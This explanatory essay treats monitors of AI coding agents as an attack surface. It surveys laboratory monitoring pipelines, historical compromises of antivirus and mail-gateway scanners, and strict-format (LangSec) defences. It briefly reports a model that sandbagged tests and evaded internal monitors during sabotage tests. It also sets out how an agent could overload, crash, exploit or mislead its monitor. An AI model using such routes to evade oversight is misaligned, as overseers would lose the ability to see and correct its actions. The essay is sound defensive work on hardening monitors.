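# Monitors of AI Agents as an Attack Surface, and How to Harden Them

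## What a monitor reads and why reading is a risk

An AI agent is software, built around a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, and searching the web. A monitor is separate software that inspects an agent's output and actions and reports or blocks what looks harmful. Monitors often include a language model too, because a keyword search cannot determine whether a long code change matches its description. The companies that build the most capable agents now monitor much of the work those agents do in-house. They want to catch accidents, but they also cannot rule out that an agent will at some point work against them, so they treat the agent as untrusted.

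A monitor has to read what the agent wrote, which exposes it to attack. Developers of antivirus engines, mail gateways and network monitors have faced the same problem for decades. Their programs parse files and traffic from strangers, and a bug in the parsing code can let an attacker disable the program or take control of it. How much of their experience applies to monitoring AI agents depends first on what the monitor reads and which programs it uses to read it.

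### What the laboratories monitor

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes one working system. For more than 90% of employees, a language model that the company calls the supervisor checked at least 10% of the code edits and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) produced by Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The supervisor also read the earlier steps of each session, so its actual coverage was higher. It raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model filtered out the common false alarms, a tool summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. The model behind the supervisor, with different instructions, also reviewed proposed changes to shared code, and conventional security software monitored servers and staff computers.

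According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had extended this after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents by the end of August. It had also added a real-time detector for test environments. When a model tries to break out, the detector blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) after its own agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. The paper describes a tiered monitoring system. Detectors that need little computing inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the word fragment that a language model produces at each step. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing and examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence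 of events. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI said monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed the tiers as activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) extends similar monitoring to all external use of the model GPT-6 Astra that involves tools.

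A prototype monitor at Google DeepMind has reviewed a million coding-agent tasks and passes its findings to people. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) reports that most of the flagged events came from an agent that misread its instructions or was too eager to finish. Hostile input may therefore be rare at present, but a builder still has to plan for it because a single hostile item is enough to exploit some of the flaws described below.

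### One item, five stages

A hypothetical coding agent finishes a task and returns a code change, a compressed archive of test files, and a log of the commands it ran. Anthropic's supervisor reads code edits and shell commands like these, and the archive represents the many other file types that agents produce.

The monitor first *collects* the material by copying it from the agent's machine. It then *decodes* the material by unpacking the archive, splitting the log into separate commands and working out which lines of which files the change touches. Next it *judges* the material, using a language model or a set of rules to produce a verdict such as allow, hold or escalate. It then *records* the item and the verdict. Finally, it *acts* by letting the change through, blocking it or paging someone. Even a simple version of this pipeline needs about eight programs that read something the agent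 wrote.

| Stage | Program | What it reads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collect | Collector | File names, paths, sizes, raw bytes |
| Decode | Archive unpacker | The archive's index and its compressed contents |
| Decode | Code-change parser | File headers, line counts, the changed lines |
| Decode | Command-log parser | Commands, their output, timestamps, control characters |
| Judge | Language model and the software that prepares its input | Text from the change, the archive and the log |
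| Record | Log store | Excerpts of the item, and the verdict |
| Act | Dispatcher that carries out the verdict | The verdict, with any reasons or quotations in it |
| Act | Reviewer's screen | Whatever excerpts reach a human |

Eight is a low count, because if the archive holds a PDF, a spreadsheet and an image, each needs its own decoder. The dispatcher at the bottom of the table is also easy to overlook. It never opens the archive, but it reads a verdict from a model that has just read the agent's text and may be quoting it.

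Bro, a network monitor that Vern Paxson built and ran at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in the 1990s, had much the same layout. Paxson's paper *Bro* describes how a capture library copied packets (the small units that carry network traffic) off the laboratory's internet link. An "event engine" turned the packets into events, such as an attempted connection. A script expressing the site's policy decided what to do about each event, and the results went to disk and to real-time alerts. The lowest layers handled the most data and did the least work on each piece of it. OpenAI's system is similar, with detectors that use little compute below investigators that use a lot.

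Most of the programs in the table are parsers or contain one. A parser is code that turns raw bytes or text into a structure a program can use, such as a list of the files in an archive. Suppose the archive's index gives the length of a file name as 20 characters, but the name has 2,000. If the parser is written in a language that leaves length checks to the programmer, and the programmer omitted this one, the parser copies all 2,000 characters into a space meant for 20 and overwrites whatever is next to it. A flaw that lets input overwrite parts of a program's memory it should not reach is called memory corruption. Often the program just crashes, but in worse cases the overwritten memory determines what the program does next, and the file's author gains control of it.

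How useful that control is to an attacker depends on privilege, meaning what a process (a running program) may read, change or run on its computer. An attacker gains little from an unpacker that can only read one file and write to one folder. If the unpacker can also write to the log store, the attacker can rewrite the record of what the agent did.

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits what a process can do even after someone has taken it over. The agent and any code it writes are obvious things to sandbox, but OpenAI's August rules also require stronger sandboxes for "software that could be compromised while processing model outputs". Every program in the table fits that description to some degree, including those built solely for safety.

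A system's attack surface is all the places where data from an untrusted party enters it. Here that means all eight programs, plus the decoders for whatever the archive contains. Adding a ninth program to catch what the others miss improves inspection but also enlarges the attack surface.

### Why a monitor cannot turn difficult input away

Refusing malformed input is one of the easiest protections a programmer can add. A photo viewer that is given a damaged picture can show an error message and stop, with little harm done. A monitor mostly lacks this option because it must still allow or block the item it refused to read. Allowing the item would let any agent that can produce a damaged archive evade inspection, while blocking it would stop honest work whenever a tool writes a slightly irregular file.

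Paxson ran into both problems. Bro had to keep up with a link carrying up to 100 megabits a second, and when it fell behind, the system discarded packets before Bro could read them. He wrote that such losses "can completely defeat the monitoring", since the missing packets may be the ones that show the break-in. He also pointed out that an attacker can create a traffic spike to cause these losses during a break-in.

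Paxson could not treat every oddity as hostile either. Bro recognised more than 70 kinds of unusual network behaviour, and its anomaly file gained several thousand entries on a typical day, after a script had removed duplicates. The network handled about 1.2 million connections a day, and a rule that cut off every irregular one would have made it miserable to use. Paxson's site did unclassified research and could tolerate an occasional break-in, so it preferred monitoring to blocking where it could. A laboratory guarding against an agent with dangerous skills may not be able to accept that risk.

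OpenAI has accepted that blocking can disrupt legitimate work. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) warns customers that checks may slow, pause or stop such work, even when it has no obvious link to cybersecurity. In OpenAI's chat and coding products, the user may get a chance to review a paused action. When a program uses the model through OpenAI's API, the task simply stops.

Holding every awkward item for a person to review would create more work than people can do. At Anthropic's volumes in February, a researcher read about one transcript in full for every 500 flags. If unreadable files were added to that queue, an agent could fill it with them.

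### Overload, crash and subterfuge

Paxson divided attacks on a network monitor into three classes in *Attacks on the monitor* (1997), part of the 1998 conference paper that introduced Bro. He knew of no earlier discussion of attacks designed to subvert such a system, apart from the general problem of a monitor that cannot keep up.

An overload attack gives the monitor more than it can process, and the real intrusion follows while the monitor is behind. For the coding agent, the equivalent would be a flood of output or an archive that expands to an enormous size. A crash attack tries to disable the monitor by triggering a coding error or exhausting its memory or disk space. Paxson noted that an attacker who studies the source code closely may need only one packet to trigger the error. A subterfuge attack misleads the monitor about the meaning of what it reads, for example by getting it to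 interpret a message differently from the recipient. Another example would be a code change that looks like routine tidying to the monitor but does something else when it runs.

Successful subterfuge is harder to notice than overload or a crash because the monitor keeps running and reports nothing wrong, as it would if there had been no attack. An overloaded monitor drops data, and Bro kept a running count of dropped packets. A crashed monitor is visibly absent, and Paxson had ways to log the crash and keep recording traffic. A monitor's own statistics therefore cannot show how common subterfuge is. Google DeepMind found that most flagged events were innocent, but that finding doesn't cover events its monitor failed to flag.

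Measuring whether a monitor can be deceived requires staging the deception, so that someone outside the monitor knows the truth. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra. When testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. These results show that a model customers already use can evade monitoring when instructed to. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor.

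Paxson assumed that attackers knew Bro's source code, but that they controlled only one end of any connection and had not seen the site's policy script. The last two assumptions made his task manageable, but both look weaker for an AI agent. The agent writes both the code change and the archive. If it also writes the command log, the monitor has no record from an honest second party to check against, which is a good reason to have separate software record the commands. A coding agent that works in its developer's own codebase might also find the monitor's instructions there.

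His classes also omit a case that is important for AI monitors. The coding error behind a crash may be a memory corruption flaw, and a skilled enough attacker can use some of those flaws to take control of the monitor instead of stopping it. The monitor then keeps running and reports whatever the attacker chooses. This attack exploits the same kind of error as a crash attack, but from the outside its result looks like subterfuge.

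### The arithmetic of eight readers

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the eight programs in the table has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that the agent could use. Nobody has measured that figure. Each program is then sound with probability 0.95. If the flaws are independent, all eight are sound with probability 0.95^8, or about 66%, so the chance of at least one usable flaw is

1 − 0.95^8 ≈ 34%.

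With sixteen programs it would be about 56%. If better engineering cut the chance per program to 1%, eight programs would give about 8%. A builder can lower the overall chance by removing programs or improving them, and can compare the two options by how much each lowers it.

The assumption that the flaws are independent is weak, because programs often share a decompression library or a text-handling routine, and a flaw in the shared code appears in all of them. Shared code can also make the headline chance of at least one flaw look better. If the eight flaws always occurred together, that chance would fall to 5%, whereas if no two ever occurred together, it would be 40%.

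In doing so, it weakens the backup that a second check provides. If two checks each miss 5% of harmful changes and their failures are independent, a harmful change gets past both once in 400 attempts. If they fail on the same inputs, it gets past both once in 20, and the second check adds nothing.

Anthropic's February system shows how this could arise with language models. The supervisor that read coding sessions and the reviewer that read proposed code changes both ran on Claude Opus 4.5, while the false-alarm filter and the summariser both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A passage that misleads the supervisor might well mislead the reviewer too, since they are the same model with different instructions. Anthropic tested the supervisor on four sets of staged or edited transcripts, and it caught between 91% and 100% of the bad ones. Those tests measured the supervisor's judgement but did not cover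 the filter or the software that unpacks and prepares the material. They also do not show how often the supervisor and the reviewer would miss the same change, which determines how much protection the reviewer adds.

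## Scanners taken over by the files and traffic they inspected

Anthropic's tests of its supervisor left out the software that unpacks and prepares what the supervisor reads. Antivirus engines, firewalls and mail gateways contain the same kind of software, and researchers and attackers have found flaws in it for more than twenty years.

### Why scanners need so many decoders

Antivirus scanners recognise much known malware by comparing its bytes with patterns from earlier samples. A packer defeats this comparison by compressing a program and adding a short routine that restores it when it runs, so the packed copy looks quite different from the original. A scanner that blocked every packed program would also block a lot of ordinary software, because developers use packers for legitimate reasons such as making downloads smaller.

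Tavis Ormandy, who looked for flaws in antivirus products for Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero, described how vendors deal with packers. They write dedicated unpackers for common ones. For rare or custom ones, they use an emulator, which imitates a computer closely enough for the suspect program to run and unpack itself while the scanner records the result.

Scanners need still more decoders for documents and archives. An older PowerPoint file consists of records inside streams inside a container that works like a small disk, and a scanner must decode all three layers to reach a macro, a small program embedded in the document. Some RAR archives contain instructions that the unpacker must run on a miniature virtual computer to recover the contents, so a scanner that looks inside them needs its own copy of that virtual computer.

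A scanner's file-parsing code is hard to make safe because it can't rely on anything in the file. The programmer has to check every stated length and position for every format, including old formats that few other programs still read. Symantec, for instance, kept unpackers for a few older versions of one commercial packer. If a scanner dropped an old format, attackers could hide malware in it.

A very small mistake caused a flaw in Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program that comes with Windows. One of Defender's unpackers went through a list of a program's sections and checked whether each began before the previous one. Maddie Stone's *CVE-2021-1647* explains that the check did not cover two sections that began at the same place, so the unpacker reserved too little memory for the data it copied. Microsoft's fix in January 2021 made the unpacker stop with an error in that case, but attackers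 were already using the flaw by then. Stone saw little sign that anyone had extensively fuzzed the code, which means feeding it huge numbers of damaged or random files to see what breaks. The emulator also ran outside a sandbox by default.

Such mistakes are more dangerous in a scanner than in a photo viewer for two reasons. A scanner opens files automatically, so the victim does not have to click on anything. It also tends to run with high privileges, because it has to read every file on the machine.

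### A worm that spread through firewalls

In March 2004 a worm, a program that copies itself between computers, spread through firewalls made by Internet Security Systems (ISS). The firewalls contained a module that analysed application traffic, including messages from the chat service ICQ. The module treated any packet from a certain port as a reply from an ICQ server, and the code that parsed those replies could copy in more data than the memory set aside for it could hold.

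The security company eEye found the flaw on 8 March. eEye and ISS announced it jointly on 18 March, and ISS released a repaired version the same day. The worm, named Witty after a phrase in its code, appeared at about 8:45 the next evening, Pacific time.

Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, timed the outbreak with a "network telescope", a block of about 1/256 of all internet addresses with almost no real computers behind it, run by the internet measurement group CAIDA. Since the worm sent packets to random addresses, roughly one in every 256 arrived there. The telescope registered 110 infected machines in the first 10 seconds and 160 after 30 seconds. A machine sending 60 packets a second would take about four seconds on average to reach the telescope, so the earliest counts are probably a little low.

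No worm could have found 110 vulnerable machines that quickly by guessing addresses. Shannon and Moore concluded that whoever released Witty had either a list of targets or a set of computers they already controlled. After the first minute, the infection followed an ordinary growth curve and peaked at about 45 minutes, when Witty had reached most of the vulnerable machines. The total was at most 12,000. After each burst of 20,000 packets, the worm overwrote a random part of the machine's hard disk. Half the infected machines had stopped sending packets within 12 hours, and Shannon and Moore thought this was mainly because Witty had crashed them.

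The owners of those machines had done more for their security than most people by installing a firewall, and the patch had been out for only a day. Shannon said in the San Diego Supercomputer Center's *CAIDA Researchers Track the Wicked Witty Worm* (2004) that the vulnerable population was small, "but it nailed just about all of them". She and Moore argued that a security model in which users must keep up with patches was not viable. Their argument applies less to an AI laboratory, which could patch its own monitor in one place, than to thousands of separate owners. It is more worrying for a laboratory that using an uncommon product did not protect Witty's victims. The worm infected about a tenth as many machines as the next smallest widespread worm. A monitor that runs at a single company is rarer still, but the agent it watches might have a reason to attack it.

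### A passive appliance that ran what it read

FireEye sold monitoring appliances that large organisations installed where their internal networks met the internet. Each appliance received a copy of all the traffic, extracted any files and scanned them. In 2015 Ormandy and his colleague Natalie Silvanovich found that they could take over an appliance by sending a file across the network it monitored.

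The appliance had a separate helper program for each type of file, including Flash files, Mac disk images and PNG pictures. The helper for Java archives used JODE, an open-source decompiler, to turn compiled programs back into readable source code, which it then searched for suspicious patterns. Some programs scramble their text to hide it, and JODE recovered this text by running the program's own unscrambling code. Ormandy showed that an attacker could get JODE to run other code the same way, and that this code could issue commands to the appliance.

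FireEye called its monitoring interface passive because the appliance only received copies of traffic and, in its usual configuration, could not alter the original. But the appliance still had to decode every file, and the flaw was in the decoding. An attacker could have exploited it just by emailing someone at the organisation, even if the recipient never opened the message. The attacker would then have had access to everyone's email, passwords, downloads and browsing history, far more than an employee's laptop would expose. The appliance also typically had a second connection to the internet, for updates and management, which the attacker could have used to send data out.

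FireEye gave customers temporary protection within hours of the report, and within two days it fully fixed the flaw that let attackers run commands on the machine. Those commands initially ran under the account that processed suspicious files, which could already read sensitive network data. A second flaw let that account gain full control of the machine. FireEye asked for more time to fix this flaw, so it was still open when Ormandy published, and he redacted its details.

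The FireEye appliance is the closest in design to an AI monitor of all the products in this section. Both work from copies, use a different decoder for each type of file and have access to much sensitive material. The cause of the flaw is also relevant, because JODE ran part of its input by design, not because of a memory-handling error. Anyone building a monitor for a coding agent, whose output may include build scripts and test suites, would need to find every helper program that executes any part of what it reads.

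### One engine in two dozen products

In June 2016, Ormandy reported several design and maintenance errors by Symantec. The company ran some of its unpackers in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and every other program. A mistake in an unpacker could therefore corrupt the operating system's memory. In one case, a packed file contained two different size values, and the unpacker used the first to reserve memory and the second to decide how much data to copy. On Mac and Linux, the same error occurred in a process with full administrator rights.

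Symantec also used one scanning engine across its whole range, from home antivirus to mail servers. US-CERT's *Symantec and Norton Security Products Contain Critical Vulnerabilities* (2016) reported 24 affected products. Part of the engine came from open-source libraries for reading archives, which Ormandy found Symantec had not updated for at least seven years. Symantec's products still contained dozens of publicly known flaws, some with working exploits.

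One of Ormandy's findings was in code that the engine used only for its more aggressive checks. By default, the engine turned those checks on automatically for only some files, so a file's contents helped determine how much code would process it. OpenAI's tiered monitoring works similarly, with detectors that need little computing passing suspicious cases to investigators that read much more. This saves computing, but the deeper tiers have to be as robust as the first, even though they handle fewer items.

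All Norton products updated themselves. According to Symantec's advisory, which the Australian response team AusCERT redistributed as *Security Advisories Relating to Symantec Products* (2016), administrators had to upgrade the company's main business product themselves on some systems and install separate fixes on mail servers running Exchange or Domino, which receive files from strangers all day. The advisory covered seven flaws in how the engine handled formats such as RAR, ZIP and CAB. Symantec expected them to cause a crash in most cases and give an attacker control of the machine in some. Ormandy had written an exploit for one of them that he described as completely reliable. Both accounts can be right, because most malformed files only crash a program, but a skilled attacker can craft one that takes control of the machine.

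Two other vendors had similar problems. The CERT Coordination Center's *Sophos Antivirus contains multiple vulnerabilities* (2012) briefly lists the flaws Ormandy had found in that product, including memory corruption in the code that handles CAB and RAR archives and encrypted PDFs. The CAB parser reserved 32,768 bytes for blocks of data that could be almost twice as long. The list also includes design flaws that weakened protections in Windows and Internet Explorer, making other programs easier to attack.

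Sophos licensed its engine to other companies. Cisco (2012) warned that its mail and web security appliances were vulnerable if customers had set them to use Sophos. It began distributing a repaired engine on 13 November, eight days after the flaws became public. A single flaw would have affected both checks at an organisation that ran Sophos on its desktops and a Cisco appliance using Sophos in front of its mail server, though the organisation might have believed the two were separate.

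Sophos struggled with the volume of reports. It told Ormandy that it lacked the resources to repair everything in one release. It first estimated six months for one simple repair, then cut that to two. In *Sophail*, the paper that gave the details, Ormandy accepted that the company meant well but judged it "clearly ill-equipped" to handle one cooperative researcher. Sophos replied that nobody had seen the flaws used in real attacks (Brewster, 2012, *Google Researcher*) and promised further fixes from 28 November.

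Kaspersky was much better at fixing flaws. Ormandy sent the company dozens of reports in 2015, covering formats from Android programs to Windows help files, and praised its response times as record-breaking. But one flaw was unusually easy to exploit because Kaspersky had not used a standard compiler protection that had been on by default for years. Other products, such as the ZoneAlarm firewall, used the Kaspersky engine and needed the same fix. Ormandy urged vendors to put unpackers, emulators and parsers in sandboxes instead of running them with the highest privileges.

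The previous section's example assumed a 5% chance that a program has a usable flaw. That figure looks too low for an engine like Symantec's, which had seven flaws in a single advisory. It may be more accurate for a small parser that somebody has fuzzed thoroughly and keeps up to date.

### Seven months inside a mail gateway

Barracuda Networks sells mail gateways, appliances that screen incoming email for spam and malware. On 18 May 2023 it learned of unusual traffic coming from some of them. Barracuda (2023) traced the problem the next day to the module that first screens attachments. When an email carried a TAR archive, the module put the names of the files inside into a system command without checking them properly. An attacker could write a file name that the gateway would run as a command, with the gateway's own privileges.

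Barracuda hired Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, to investigate. Mandiant's report, *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability* (Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023), dated the first hostile emails to 10 October 2022, 220 days before Barracuda noticed anything. Almost a third of the victims were government agencies. The investigators attributed the campaign, with high confidence, to an espionage group working in support of China. They thought the group had probably made its emails look like ordinary spam so that analysts would not examine them. The gateway's software still had to process the attachments.

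Barracuda sent out a patch on 20 May and a script to remove the intruders on 21 May. The attackers had altered their malware by 22 May, and over the next two days they worked intensively to keep their access to victims in at least 16 countries. Barracuda then told customers to replace any compromised appliance, regardless of which patches it had received, and supplied the replacements free.

The patch fixed the flaw but did not necessarily remove intruders. Some of the malware was disguised as Barracuda's own services, and one tool hid the intruders' processes from the list an administrator would check. In a notice reprinted by the security news site HSToday, the FBI reported that patched appliances remained at risk if attackers had already broken into them. It also warned that scanning the appliance might not reveal the intrusion, so organisations needed to search their network logs as well.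 In *Barracuda Networks Releases Update to Address ESG Vulnerability*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA told customers who had managed the appliance through powerful administrator accounts to check how those accounts had been used, in case the attackers had moved on to the rest of the network.

The patch did protect appliances that the attackers had not yet reached. By late August, neither Barracuda nor Mandiant had found any that were newly compromised after 20 May. In December, the same group returned through a different flaw. The gateway's open-source virus scanner, Amavis, used another open-source library to read Excel spreadsheets, and a flaw in that library allowed a hostile spreadsheet to run code on the gateway. Barracuda updated its appliances on 21 December and disclosed the flaw three days later. The library's maintainers did not release a fix for its other users until 29 December.

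Libraesva's *Security advisory* (2025) describes a similar attack with a better outcome. Attackers exploited a mail gateway with a compressed attachment, using a flaw in the step that removes active code from files inside certain archives. Their commands ran under an account with few privileges, whereas Barracuda's flaw had given administrator rights, according to the FBI. Libraesva sent a fix to every supported appliance within 17 hours of discovering the flaw, and it confirmed one incident.

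### What researchers showed and what attackers did

A researcher who takes over a scanner in a laboratory proves that the flaw is real, but not that anyone would find it and use it in an attack. The table separates laboratory demonstrations from evidence of real attacks.

| Product | Cause | Evidence | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISS firewalls, 2004 | Memory corruption in a chat parser | Worm | Available a day before the worm |
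| Sophos, 2012 | Memory corruption in several parsers, plus design errors | Researcher; Sophos knew of no attacks | In stages, over more than two months |
| Kaspersky, 2015 | Memory corruption in an unpacker, among dozens of reports | Researcher | Fast, but partly unfinished at publication |
| FireEye, 2015 | Decompiler ran part of the file | Researchers | Two days; second flaw took longer |
| Symantec, 2016 | Memory corruption in unpackers; old libraries | Researcher; Symantec knew of no attacks | Automatic for some products, manual for others |
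| Microsoft Defender, 2021 | Memory corruption in an unpacker | Attacks before the repair | Engine update |
| Barracuda, 2022–2023 | File name run as a command | Attacks for seven months | Patch in two days; replacement of compromised appliances |
| Barracuda, December 2023 | Spreadsheet library ran hostile code | Attacks before the repair | Automatic update |
| Libraesva, 2025 | Attachment cleaning led to commands | One confirmed attack | 17 hours |

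Ormandy's cases show that unpackers in several leading products had serious flaws at the same time. They don't show how common such flaws were, because he picked products he expected to be weak and nobody published a list of those in which no serious flaws were found. The attacks are better evidence that such flaws matter in practice, though their reliability varied. CERT-EU's *Microsoft Defender Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2021) confirmed that attackers were exploiting the Defender flaw but noted that the technique did not yet work in all situations. The attackers who targeted Barracuda had a method that worked well enough to sustain a worldwide campaign.

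A vendor's assurance that it knows of no attacks has limited value. Barracuda could honestly have given one from October 2022 until mid-May 2023, while attacks it didn't know about were under way. Ormandy also cited a price list published by WikiLeaks as evidence of a trade in antivirus exploits, and a buyer who plans to use an exploit has good reason to keep it secret.

Google's annual count of zero-days shows that attackers still target this class of product. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) tracked 90 zero-days in 2025, defined as flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was public. Of these, 43 were in business products, including 21 in security and networking products. That last category includes routers and remote-access systems as well as scanners, so at most 21 of the recorded flaws were in scanners. The real total may be larger, because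 the count covers only attacks that somebody noticed, and many of these devices can't run software that would detect an intruder.

In three of the five attacks in the table, the scanner or a library it used ran part of the input as a command or as code, so the intruders did not need memory corruption. Charrier and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger set of zero-days, where memory corruption accounted for roughly 35% and attackers of business products often relied on injected commands, which are simpler to exploit.

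### How far the comparison with AI monitors holds

In all of these cases, people attacked commercial scanners. The cases are useful to builders of AI monitors only to the extent that AI monitors resemble those scanners.

An AI monitor, like a mail gateway, reads material from an untrusted source. It also opens that material automatically, which was enough to expose every product in the table. A coding agent's archive can hold most of the formats that caused problems for antivirus vendors, along with source code in dozens of languages.

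The problem of shared engines also applies to AI monitors, and a laboratory could easily share more code than it realises. Very few teams will write their own code for reading PDFs or spreadsheets. They will take a widely used library, as Amavis did, and may use it in the collector, the log viewer and the reviewer's screen. Symantec's seven-year-old libraries show what happens when nobody is responsible for tracking borrowed code. A list of every library in the pipeline and the version in use would have exposed that problem years earlier.

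The comparison with antivirus engines is weakest on the age of the code. Many of the flaws in those engines came from code that had built up over many years in languages such as C, which leave memory management to the programmer. A team starting a monitor now can use a memory-safe language, which prevents a program from reading or writing outside the memory it has reserved. Stone listed using Rust, a memory-safe language, among the changes that could have prevented the Defender flaw. Using such a language would remove a large group of flaws, including the ones behind Witty and most of Ormandy's findings. It would not have protected FireEye's or Barracuda's customers, because JODE is written in Java, which is memory-safe, and Barracuda's screening module was written in Perl, which also manages memory automatically. New code in a safe language also often calls an older C library to decompress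 an archive or decode an image, so a builder has to check those libraries as well.

Vendors also faced attackers they could not identify, and anyone could obtain a copy of the product and practise on it in private. Ormandy and his colleagues tested a real FireEye appliance on a small network of their own, and he studied its decompiler outside the device. By contrast, a laboratory monitoring AI agents knows which agent produced each item, can record everything the agent does and can keep the monitor's code and error messages away from it. These advantages help only if the laboratory uses them. If the monitor returns detailed errors for files it can't read, the agent can learn a lot about how the monitor processes the agent's output. The open-source parts of the pipeline are public in any case.

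AI laboratories have a firmer advantage in repairing flaws. Symantec had to reach customers who ran dozens of versions of its products, and the owners of ISS firewalls had about a day to install an update that many had probably not heard of. An AI laboratory runs its own monitor and can stop the agents while it repairs the flaw. But it can't count on learning of the flaw in time. FireEye and Symantec learned of theirs from a researcher who wanted to help, while Barracuda learned from strange traffic after seven months.

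These cases support running decoders with fewer privileges and having fewer of them. A laboratory can reduce the number it needs by deciding which formats its agent may submit and rejecting everything else. Vendors did not have this option. Barracuda, for example, could not reject all TAR archives and spreadsheets, because its customers needed to receive them. The cases do not show that organisations would have been safer without scanners. Ormandy advised keeping Sophos off high-value networks, but he explicitly set aside the question of how much malware antivirus products stop when he wrote about Kaspersky, and the other sources did not measure it.

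## How strict input formats prevent parser flaws

A laboratory that controls which formats its agent may submit can choose ones that are easy to check. In 2011 a group of security researchers argued that careful programming cannot make up for a bad format, because some formats are so complicated that even good programmers keep making dangerous mistakes with them. They called their approach language-theoretic security, or LangSec. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues explained it to working engineers in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* and gave the mathematics in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (2011).

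### Valid input as a language

In mathematics, a language is a set of strings, and a grammar is a set of rules that generates exactly those strings. All valid dates form a language, and so do all valid ZIP archives. A recognizer is code that decides only whether an input belongs to the language, before anything else uses it. Every program that takes input contains some kind of recognizer, since its checks determine which inputs get through, but programmers rarely know which language those checks accept. LANGSEC, the project the researchers founded, summarized its remedy in the slogan "Full recognition before processing".

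Some languages are harder to recognize than others, and the linguist Noam Chomsky ranked them by the kind of machine they require. Regular languages are the easiest. A machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognize them by reading one character at a time and storing only its current state. For example, the permitted values of a monitor's verdict field form a regular language if they are limited to "allow", "hold" and "escalate".

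A finite-state machine cannot check whether brackets are balanced if they can nest to any depth. The string (()) is balanced and (() is not, so a recognizer has to track how many brackets are still open. Suppose the machine has 100 states. It could have read anywhere from 0 to 100 opening brackets, which makes 101 cases, so at least two of them, say 7 and 12, must leave it in the same state. If seven closing brackets follow, it will accept both strings or reject both, although only the one with seven opening brackets is balanced. Context-free languages allow this sort of nesting, and their recognizers need a stack, a memory in which the program adds and removes items only at the top. JSON, a widely used format for passing data between programs, comes close to what the LangSec researchers recommend for nested data.

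Programmers often check input with regular expressions, which in their basic form describe only regular languages and so cannot match nesting of unlimited depth. Several published defences against SQL injection, an attack in which a user's text changes the meaning of a database command, relied on finite-state machines, which have the same limit, even though SQL queries can be nested. Sassaman and colleagues doubted that these defences would stop an attacker who exploited this mismatch.

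The LangSec researchers advise keeping input formats within the deterministic context-free languages, which a parser with a stack can recognize without guessing. Other context-free languages require guessing. For example, a program that checks for even-length palindromes such as 0110 from left to right cannot detect when it has reached the middle. The 2011 papers mistakenly equate deterministic context-free languages with those that have an unambiguous grammar. Even-length palindromes have an unambiguous grammar but still require guessing.

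Formats in which one field controls how the program reads another are generally harder still to check. The standard example is a number followed by that many characters, and most network protocols have length fields like this. Such formats are context-sensitive languages, so a recognizer may need to keep track of the whole input.

### Questions no checker can always answer

Some formats can carry programs. A PDF may contain JavaScript, and a TrueType font contains small programs that adjust the shapes of its letters. Computer scientists call a format Turing-complete if it can express any computation. If an input in such a format is valid only when its program behaves well, no checker can correctly tell for every input whether it is valid.

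Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no checker can always tell whether a program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs it on the program's own code and then does the opposite, looping forever if the checker predicts a stop and stopping if it predicts a loop. The checker would be wrong about that program, so it can't exist. Mathematicians call a question undecidable when no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

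This limit applies to what a program does, but the founding papers sometimes overextend it to syntax. Sassaman and colleagues wrote that validating SQL became hopeless once the language gained recursive queries. A program can check whether an SQL query is grammatical, but it cannot always predict what the query will do. A checker can also reject every program it cannot prove harmless, if its users can tolerate losing some harmless ones.

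A monitor and the program that finally uses a file also need to accept the same language. Otherwise, the monitor may approve the file as one thing and the program may treat it as another. No algorithm can determine, for every pair of context-free grammars, whether both define the same language. An algorithm does exist for deterministic context-free grammars, which is the main reason for the advice to stay within that class. In *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, a 2016 catalogue of parsing errors, Momot, Bratus and colleagues conceded that developers could hardly use that algorithm in practice, and recommended generating parsers directly from a written grammar instead. Even programs that accept exactly the same strings can extract different meanings from them.

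### Weird machines and shotgun parsing

An attacker doesn't need a Turing-complete format if the parser has a suitable bug. *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) explains that such a bug adds states the program's designer didn't plan for, and that crafted input can move the program predictably from one of these states to the next. Each predictable step works like an instruction, so the attacker is in effect programming an unintended computer, which hackers call a weird machine. Skilled attackers use it to turn a crash into full control.

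Momot and colleagues argue that in all flaws of this kind, the program processes invalid input that it should have rejected. Often the reason is shotgun parsing, in which the programmer scatters input checks throughout the code that processes the input. Such a program may detect an error only after acting on part of the input, leaving it in an unpredictable state. Symantec's unpacker, which accepted two conflicting size values, fits this description. A recognizer that ran before unpacking began could have compared the two values and rejected the file.

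A correct TAR recognizer would not have stopped the attack on Barracuda's mail gateway, because the TAR format permits almost any character in a file name. The attacker's file name became dangerous only when the gateway put it into a system command. A LangSec researcher would reply that the developers should have defined a much narrower language for any text used that way. That is sound advice, but programmers then have to define "valid" separately for each use of the data, because a published file format cannot do it for them.

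The 2016 catalogue lists seven errors, each with a real flaw to illustrate it.

| Error | What goes wrong | Published case | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shotgun parsing | Checks are mixed into code that already uses the data | Rails web framework, 2016: a missing check on dots in a path let requests reach other folders | Finish all checks first |
| Overpowered input code | The parser can do more than the format requires | Elasticsearch search engine, 2015: query scripts in a full programming language could run any code | A small language made for the purpose |
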